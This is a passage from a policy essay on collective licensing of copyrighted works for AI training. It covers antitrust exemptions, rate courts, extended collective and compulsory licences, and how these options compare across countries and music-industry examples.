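The head start shrinks as older models go out of date. In an experiment on personalized news recommendations, Peukert and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared after a day and a half without new data on what each reader clicked. A language model goes out of date far more slowly, because grammar and arithmetic don't change.

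How courts treat past training may matter more. Suppose an established developer has used text for four years that would have cost $50 million a year to license. If training is fair use, neither it nor a new competitor has to pay. If training infringes and the developer owes $200 million for past use, it loses much of its advantage. If it agrees to pay future fees in a settlement that releases past claims, it keeps the $200 million, while a new competitor pays from its first day. A pool that wants to avoid entrenching the leaders should therefore not release past claims for little money.

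Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center, deny that data is a barrier to entry. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek had matched leading models at much lower cost, and start-ups could build on open-weight models instead of training from scratch. Abbott and Marar also expect smaller, better datasets and synthetic data to reduce how much text developers need.

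Many new models have appeared, but most of their developers entered the market while they could scrape the web without paying. Abbott and Marar note that GPT-3 and xAI's Grok were trained entirely on public web data. Their evidence suggests that entry is possible when data is nearly free, but it does not show what would happen if every developer needed licences. The chatbot market was also still concentrated in December 2025, when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, had a combined share of 73.9 percent.

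*Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never paid for news before its deal with the Associated Press. A year earlier, Sag had listed Anthropic among the developers with content deals, so the two accounts may conflict. If Ehsan is right, a start-up became one of the leading developers without a paid news licence. But it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, which few start-ups could have survived.

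For a developer competing with the leaders, computing is a greater obstacle than licensing. Martens cites a plan by Meta to use 350,000 processors at about $30,000 each, which comes to more than $10 billion. A licence at $50 million a year would add little to that, but it would be a large expense for companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Abbott and Marar report that Mistral had raised $553 million and Cohere $435 million by March 2024, so the licence would use up about a tenth of either sum every year.

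Cheaper training would make licence fees a larger share of a developer's costs. A $50 million licence is a third of the total for a developer that spends $100 million on computing, but more than nine-tenths if better methods reduce the computing cost to $5 million. The advances that Abbott and Marar expect to open the market could therefore make data the main expense, unless fees fall too.

### Large publishers inside the pool

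Licensing could entrench the largest rightsholders as well. Carrier and Slater expect most of the money to go to companies such as Universal Music, which owns publishing rights in more than 5 million songs, and Getty, which claims 625 million items. The market so far fits that prediction. Most publishers receive nothing, according to an Open Markets Institute study summarized in Newstex's *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes* (2026). The Media Copilot suggests that mid-sized publishers may be in the worst position, because they lack the large publishers' lawyers, while the smallest mostly want to be discovered. In AdNews's *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, who co-founded an independent Australian publisher, says News Corp's deal with OpenAI was an exception.

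A pool would let small owners take part in licensing, but large owners might still control the pool. Suppose three publishers each earn 20 percent of a pool's revenue and 10,000 small sites share the other 40 percent. If votes are proportional to revenue, the three publishers can choose the payment formula that suits them. If every member has one vote, the small sites can vote themselves most of the money, and the publishers will leave and sell licenses directly. ASCAP divides its board equally between writers and publishers, but it still changed its rules to suit EMI and Sony when they wanted to withdraw their online rights.

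A data pool could reserve half its board for small members and require both halves to approve any change to the payment formula. It would still have to offer the large publishers enough to stay. It should also publish its prices and license every developer that pays them, since a board of large publishers might see little reason to consider a start-up's application.

Even a fair division among members may leave authors with little. Carrier and Slater calculate that publishers and lawyers will receive more than 60 percent of the Anthropic settlement. Authors will generally get about $1,500 a book.

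### What new music services needed

Stratton also points to music and video services, where new companies repeatedly said they could not afford licences before services such as Pandora and Spotify succeeded with them. But these examples leave out services that failed or never opened. Turntable.fm, where users played songs for one another, closed its original service in 2013. Its co-founder Billy Chasen wrote that the company had spent more than a quarter of its cash on lawyers, royalties and related services.

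Music is still a useful comparison because the decrees guarantee a streaming service a licence for the songs in ASCAP's and BMI's catalogues, but not for the recordings. To offer recordings on demand, the service must reach agreements with record companies, which are free to refuse.

Spotify opened in Europe in 2008 but did not reach the United States until 2011, after long negotiations with the record companies. Its contract with Sony Music, which The Verge published in 2015, provided for up to $42.5 million in advances over three years for the American service. At the 1.85 percent rate that the court set for Pandora, a new service with revenue of $20 million would owe ASCAP $370,000 a year. The advances paid for a different and more expensive right, so the gap does not measure the effect of the decree. But a service owes an advance even if it finds no customers, while a percentage fee grows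 with its sales.

The comparison can show that a right to a licence stops one seller from delaying or blocking a newcomer, but not that ASCAP's decree made streaming possible, because every on-demand service also needed the record companies' consent. Pandora comes closer to a test. As an internet radio service, it had a legal right to use recordings as well as songs, so it launched in 2005 without needing any large record company's consent. But a guaranteed licence is of little use to a start-up if the fee is too high. In 2007, a steep rise in the official rate for recordings threatened to close Pandora, which survived on lower rates negotiated in 2009.

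Training data is also easier to replace than music, which helps newcomers. A streaming service without Sony's recordings would soon lose listeners, but a developer can usually replace one general news publisher with another. Scarce material, such as some medical archives, is the exception.

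## Antitrust exemptions, supervision and compulsory licences

Pandora could launch without a large record company's consent because Congress had created a compulsory licence for internet radio. Such a licence lets someone use a work without the owner's permission, at a fee that a public body can set. Data owners could instead form a collective under ordinary antitrust law and defend it if somebody sues. There are several other legal forms between these two options.

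| Legal form | What owners may do together | Who checks the price | Who can refuse a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary antitrust law | Sell a joint product, if it survives the rule of reason | Nobody in advance | The collective, and each owner separately |
| Justice Department guidance | Carry out the plan that the department reviewed | Nobody in advance | The collective, and each owner separately |
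| Consent decree like ASCAP's | Sell blanket licences on the decree's terms | Rate court | Only owners who stay out of the collective |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever the statute lists, which may include a boycott | Nobody, unless the statute appoints someone | Owners separately, and together if the statute allows it |
| Extended collective licence | License a whole class of works, including those of non-members | Usually negotiation, under public oversight | Any owner who opts out |
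| Compulsory licence | Negotiate or collect the fee | A public body | Nobody |

### What the Justice Department can promise

A group can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. In 1997 the department issued a favourable letter for a pool of patents on MPEG-2, a standard for compressing video. An independent expert kept out patents that were not essential, the owners stayed free to license separately, and the pool promised to license everyone on the same terms. A data pool could copy most of these safeguards.

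A letter is much easier to get than a new law but offers less protection. The department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind states or private companies. A developer that disliked the pool's price could still sue and, if it won, collect three times its losses.

Copyright owners disagreed about whether this is enough in their comments for the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published in May 2025. The Authors Guild, the Graphic Artists Guild and the National Writers Union wanted an antitrust exemption. The trade associations of the big book publishers and film studios thought it was too early to change the law, and Getty Images asked only for guidance. This split is roughly what one would expect, since freelance illustrators, unlike film studios, usually can't negotiate alone.

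The U.S. Copyright Office noted that courts had accepted collective licensing with safeguards such as direct licences. It encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance, including on the benefit of an antitrust exemption. The department does not appear to have published any guidance.

Nobody can apply for a consent decree, because a decree settles a lawsuit that the government has brought. A pool that wanted similar supervision could promise in its contracts to license every developer and to accept licence fees set by an arbitrator. It could then ask the Department of Justice to review the arrangement.

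### Exemptions already in the law

Congress has let copyright owners agree on prices before, but it has nearly always limited their power to enforce them. Four sections of the Copyright Act do this for particular uses:

- **Section 112** covers the temporary copies of recordings that some music services make in order to transmit them.
- **Section 114** covers recordings played on internet and satellite radio.
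- **Section 115** covers copies of songs, including downloads and on-demand streams.
- **Section 118** covers public broadcasters' use of published music and pictures.

Each section lets owners agree on fees and divide the money "notwithstanding any provision of the antitrust laws", and lets users, such as internet radio stations, bargain as a group too. Each also comes with a compulsory licence. If the talks fail, officials called Copyright Royalty Judges can set the fee and the user can go ahead, so the owners cannot hold out for their agreed price by refusing to license.

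Congress was stricter where owners can refuse a licence, as record companies can with on-demand services such as Spotify. Section 114(e) lets the companies appoint a common agent to license these services and collect the money, but each company must set its fee and main terms "unilaterally" rather than with the other companies.

Section 114(e) does not cover copying for AI training, though Congress could extend its approach to that use. Copyright owners would still compete on price, so small owners would not get the extra bargaining power that many of them want.

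One sentence in section 118 comes closer to what they want. It lets owners of nondramatic literary works, such as essays and novels, agree on the fees they will accept from public broadcasters. The broadcasters have no compulsory licence for these works, so the owners can still refuse to license them. This is a narrow precedent for joint pricing without a rate court, because the only buyers are non-profit stations.

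Farmers have a broader exemption. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets them market their products through a cooperative, which can set a common price. The cooperative must operate for its members' benefit, do at least half its business with them, and either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8 percent a year. The Secretary of Agriculture can order a cooperative to stop raising prices unduly, but no secretary appears to have issued such an order. Because the Secretary's job includes helping farmers, the Secretary may not be the best person to protect their customers.

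In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court denied the exemption to an association of chicken producers because some members raised no chickens themselves. A similar rule for data would admit authors and photographers but exclude companies that had only bought the rights to other people's work, including most record companies and many publishers.

The labour exemption lets workers form unions, bargain over pay and strike. It rests partly on the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour "is not a commodity". The exemption generally does not cover people who sell goods. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to treat a dispute between independent fishermen and a packing company as a labour dispute, because it concerned the sale of fish. A freelance writer who licenses a finished article is in much the same position.

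Some independent contractors qualify for the labour exemption. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race to get higher pay, even if they were not employees, because the dispute was about their labour. By that reasoning, writers whom a developer hires to produce new training examples might be able to strike, but they would probably break antitrust law if they jointly withheld articles they had already written.

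### The White House recommendation and the bills in Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate collectively for payment from AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". It added that such a law should not address when or whether developers need a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful, but wants the courts to decide.

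Congress could follow both parts of this advice, since the right to bargain together is separate from the right to be paid. But an exemption would be worth much less to owners if courts decided that developers need no licence.

Few bills have taken up the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated on 17 November, lists proposals that would make developers liable for training on copyrighted works, require them to disclose those works, or let owners subpoena training records. It mentions none that would let owners bargain jointly. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no provision on copyright or collective licensing in a broad federal AI bill.

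Some other proposals also conflict with the White House's wish to leave fair use to the courts. Lemley warned that a Senate Republican plan "might grandfather in the existing models" and lock in an oligopoly, according to S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026).

The closest match to the White House recommendation is a bill for independent musicians. The bill predates the recommendation, as Representative Deborah Ross sponsored an earlier version in 2023. A new version appeared in May 2026 (Robertson, 2026, *US House bill would create antitrust safe harbor for independent musicians*). Ross and three other Democrats introduced another version on 10 June. Its supporters include the Recording Academy and A2IM, a trade association for independent record labels (Houghton, 2026, *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*).

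The *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let independent musicians and songwriters negotiate jointly with large music platforms and AI companies. They could also refuse as a group to license their music, which the lawyers in Washington were not allowed to do with their services. A music owner qualifies if it earned less than $1 million from licensing in the previous year or counts as a small business under federal standards. Those standards can include companies with hundreds of employees, so the exemption is broader than the $1 million limit suggests.

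The bill covers a music platform only if its music revenue exceeds $100 million a year, but it sets no minimum size for AI companies. All the independent musicians in the country could therefore jointly refuse to deal with a four-person start-up. The bill has no rate court, no duty to license and no rule that musicians must stay free to license separately.

The bill also has a drafting problem. One condition limits the negotiations to independent music owners and large music platforms. Read literally, that would remove the protection whenever the musicians negotiated with an AI company that was not also a music platform. A court might read the condition more generously, since the bill expressly protects negotiations with AI companies, but musicians need to know that an exemption applies before they rely on it.

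The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists collective rights organizations and compulsory licences among the options.

News publishers have sought an exemption for longer. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which senators introduced in 2021, would have let publishers jointly negotiate with the largest platforms and withhold their content from them for four years. Later versions excluded newspapers with 1,500 or more full-time employees and added arbitration over price. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2022 and 2023, but neither house passed it. In November 2026 publishers supported a different Senate bill, on the transparency of AI companies' bots, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content,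 and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026).

### An exemption without safeguards

If Congress let any group of rightsholders bargain with AI developers and attached no other conditions, the group would face no rate court, could require its members to sell only through it, and could refuse to deal with any developer.

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that small copyright owners may not organize at all while they fear a lawsuit. The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that antitrust risk "stands in the way of collective licensing". Even a licensing pool that would win in court might not be able to afford the case.

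The usual safeguards also have drawbacks. A rate-court case can last longer than several generations of AI models, a duty to license stops owners from threatening to refuse a license, which is their main leverage, and nonexclusivity lets a developer undermine the collective by making separate deals with its members.

A pool that sells something new and leaves its members free to license separately already has a good antitrust defence. An exemption would make that defence more certain, but its main new effect would be to let competitors fix a price or boycott a buyer without creating a joint product. Large owners of similar works would benefit most, because they can already negotiate separately and would gain mainly by ending competition among themselves. Newspapers that meet to discuss AI fees might also find it easier to coordinate subscription or advertising prices. No AI exemption would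 cover that coordination, but it would be hard to detect.

Supporters of an exemption can point out that a developer can train without permission and claim fair use, which limits the price while the law is unsettled. If the courts decide that training needs a licence, that limit disappears. An exemption that Congress passed while owners were weak would then apply to a group that could refuse licences to the whole industry.

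An antitrust exemption for small owners only would meet the strongest argument for an exemption without helping the largest companies fix prices. It would still need a size threshold, since a million small websites licensing together could become impossible for developers to avoid. A rate court would seldom be worth its cost for groups below the threshold, because developers could buy elsewhere. Any group above it should have to license every developer, leave its members free to make their own deals, and accept a fee set by an arbitrator with a firm deadline.

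### Licences that cover owners who never joined

Even a lawful collective can license only its members' works. An extended collective licence would also cover non-members' works. A collective that represents a substantial number of owners of one kind of work, such as magazine articles, gets public authorization to license all works of that kind, except those whose owners opt out. The collective negotiates its fee with users, so the law does not fix the price.

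The U.S. Copyright Office considered extended collective licensing less intrusive than a compulsory licence but did not yet recommend it. The Office wanted the voluntary market to develop first, and would consider extended licences for particular kinds of work if that market failed. The Authors Guild had proposed an extended licence to pay for past training, under which authors who opted out would keep their right to sue. For future training, the Guild would have limited the extended licence to works that people do not usually sell, while professional authors would license their work through organizations that represent them.

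The main objection to an extended licence is that it treats silence as consent, even if a writer has never heard of the collective. It also raises an antitrust problem, because it deliberately lets one body license nearly all the works in a field and so creates the market power that limits on a pool's size are meant to prevent. The body would therefore need supervision even if its members were tiny.

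A compulsory licence would completely solve the coverage problem. Some commenters told the Copyright Office it was worth considering, but most who addressed the idea opposed it or had concerns. Copyright owners expected low fees and did not want to lose control of their works, while technology companies argued they owed nothing. The Office warned that such licences take years to develop and are hard to undo.

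The history of section 115 supports that warning. In *Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation*, Keeley (2025) describes weekly negotiations in Congress between 2004 and 2007 over a bill to modernize a paper-based licensing system for digital music. Congress did not create a blanket licence for downloads and streams until 2018, and the licence took effect in 2021. Keeley still thinks Congress may need to enable collective or compulsory licences for AI in some circumstances.

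### India's mandatory licence and policy elsewhere

On 8 December 2025, an Indian government committee recommended a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties, according to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Owners could not opt out, and the royalties would depend on revenue, as the law firm Fox Mandal's *AI Training* (2025) explains. Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright-protected works* (2025) reports that developers would owe nothing until they commercialized their product.

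*Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, reports that the committee rejected both the free use that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted. Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model* reports that the committee also found extended collective licensing inadequate.

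Delaying payment until a developer has sales would help start-ups more than GEMA's minimum royalty does. But the law would need to count a large company's revenue from other products, in case the company gave its model away. The government would also have to decide how to divide the money among film, music, news and books, because these sectors could not negotiate their shares separately under a single national licence.

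The proposal seems to have stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared its second paper, which was due in February. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court ruled in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright.

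Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court thought developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. The court disagreed with the committee, but this concern applies less to the committee's plan, which would replace the separate licences with one.

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train on works unless the owners opted out. After strong opposition from creators, it said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. British law has permitted extended collective licences since 2014, but no collective appears to operate one, so passing an enabling law may not be enough to bring such licences into use.

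Advocate General Szpunar read EU law in November 2026 as already allowing training unless owners opt out, but the Court of Justice has yet to rule. EU countries may also authorize extended licences in well-defined areas where individual permission is impractical. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Spain proposed one for AI training in November 2024 and later withdrew it. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for voluntary collective licensing by sector, in a resolution that does not bind the European Commission.

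Australia ruled out an exception for AI training in October 2025. The government asked an advisory group to consider whether to create a paid collective licensing system or keep licensing voluntary, and no legislation appears to have followed. Since 2021, Australian competition law has let businesses with turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group after filing a short notice, an option that American law lacks. The notice protects them from private lawsuits and from the competition authority, but it does not cover boycotts. Larger groups can apply to the authority, which weighs the public benefits against the harm.

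### Freelance writers facing one developer

Suppose 20,000 freelance writers have kept the rights to their articles. Each writer's archive is worth $300 to a developer, but a separate contract would cost $500, so nobody makes a deal. If 5,000 of them form a pool, their archives are worth $1.5 million together. If the writers and the developer split the gain evenly, the writers would get $750,000, or $150 each, before the pool's running costs.

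The pool would probably be legal under ordinary antitrust law, because it creates a market where none existed. But defending one lawsuit could cost more than the pool's entire income. A letter from the Justice Department would not remove that risk, since the developer is the most likely plaintiff. The labour exemption would probably not apply to finished articles. A statutory exemption for small owners would help these writers a great deal, mainly by making it safe to start the pool. A right to boycott would add less, because the developer could probably replace most of their articles.

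An extended collective licence would bring in more money. If 2,000 of the 20,000 writers opted out, the licence would cover 18,000 archives and earn $2.7 million on the same terms. Of that, $1.95 million would belong to 13,000 writers who had never joined the collective, and it would have to find them. The law should specify in advance what happens to unclaimed money, because otherwise the collective's members would profit if it didn't look for these writers.

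Under a compulsory licence like India's, the writers could not keep their work from a developer they disliked, and they might wait years to be paid, until the developer sold something. They would give up little bargaining power, though, since the developer would not have dealt with them separately. For writers who care mainly about money, a compulsory licence with a reasonable fee could easily be better than a right to refuse that they cannot afford to use.

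### The three largest music companies acting together

Universal, Sony and Warner can each afford to negotiate alone. In 2025 Universal settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner settled with Udio and its competitor Suno. If the three agreed on a common price for training, a court could well apply the per se rule. The Justice Department would be unlikely to approve the plan in a letter, and if it sued, the case might end in a consent decree much like ASCAP's. The musicians' bill would not help companies of this size.

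An antitrust exemption without safeguards would let the three companies charge considerably more for their catalogues. Suppose a music generator is worth 20 to its developer without the three catalogues, 90 with any two and 100 with all three. If the companies negotiate separately, each adds 10 to what the other two provide and gets half of that, so the developer pays 15 in total. If they can refuse together, they jointly add 80 and again get half, so the developer pays 40.

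The companies could answer that their catalogues are complements, so a joint price might be lower. If the generator were worth only 60 with two catalogues, each company would add 40 and get 20. The developer would then pay 60 for separate licences but 40 for a joint one. The catalogues might be complements for a developer that has already trained on all three and needs to settle every claim. That is less likely for a developer building a new model, who could start with one or two catalogues and add music from independent labels.

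Congress would not have to decide which example is right if it required each company to keep offering a separate licence at a price it set alone. In the first example, the developer could reject the joint price and pay 15 for the three separate licences. In the second, it would choose the joint licence. The rule would work only if the companies did not coordinate their separate prices. Someone would have to check that they didn't, because three companies can coordinate more easily than thousands of writers.

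An extended collective licence would change little, because all three companies could opt out. Under a compulsory licence, they could no longer refuse a developer or insist on restrictions such as keeping generated songs inside the developer's app, unless the law included those restrictions. New music generators would gain a right to license the catalogues, though a high fee could still shut them out.
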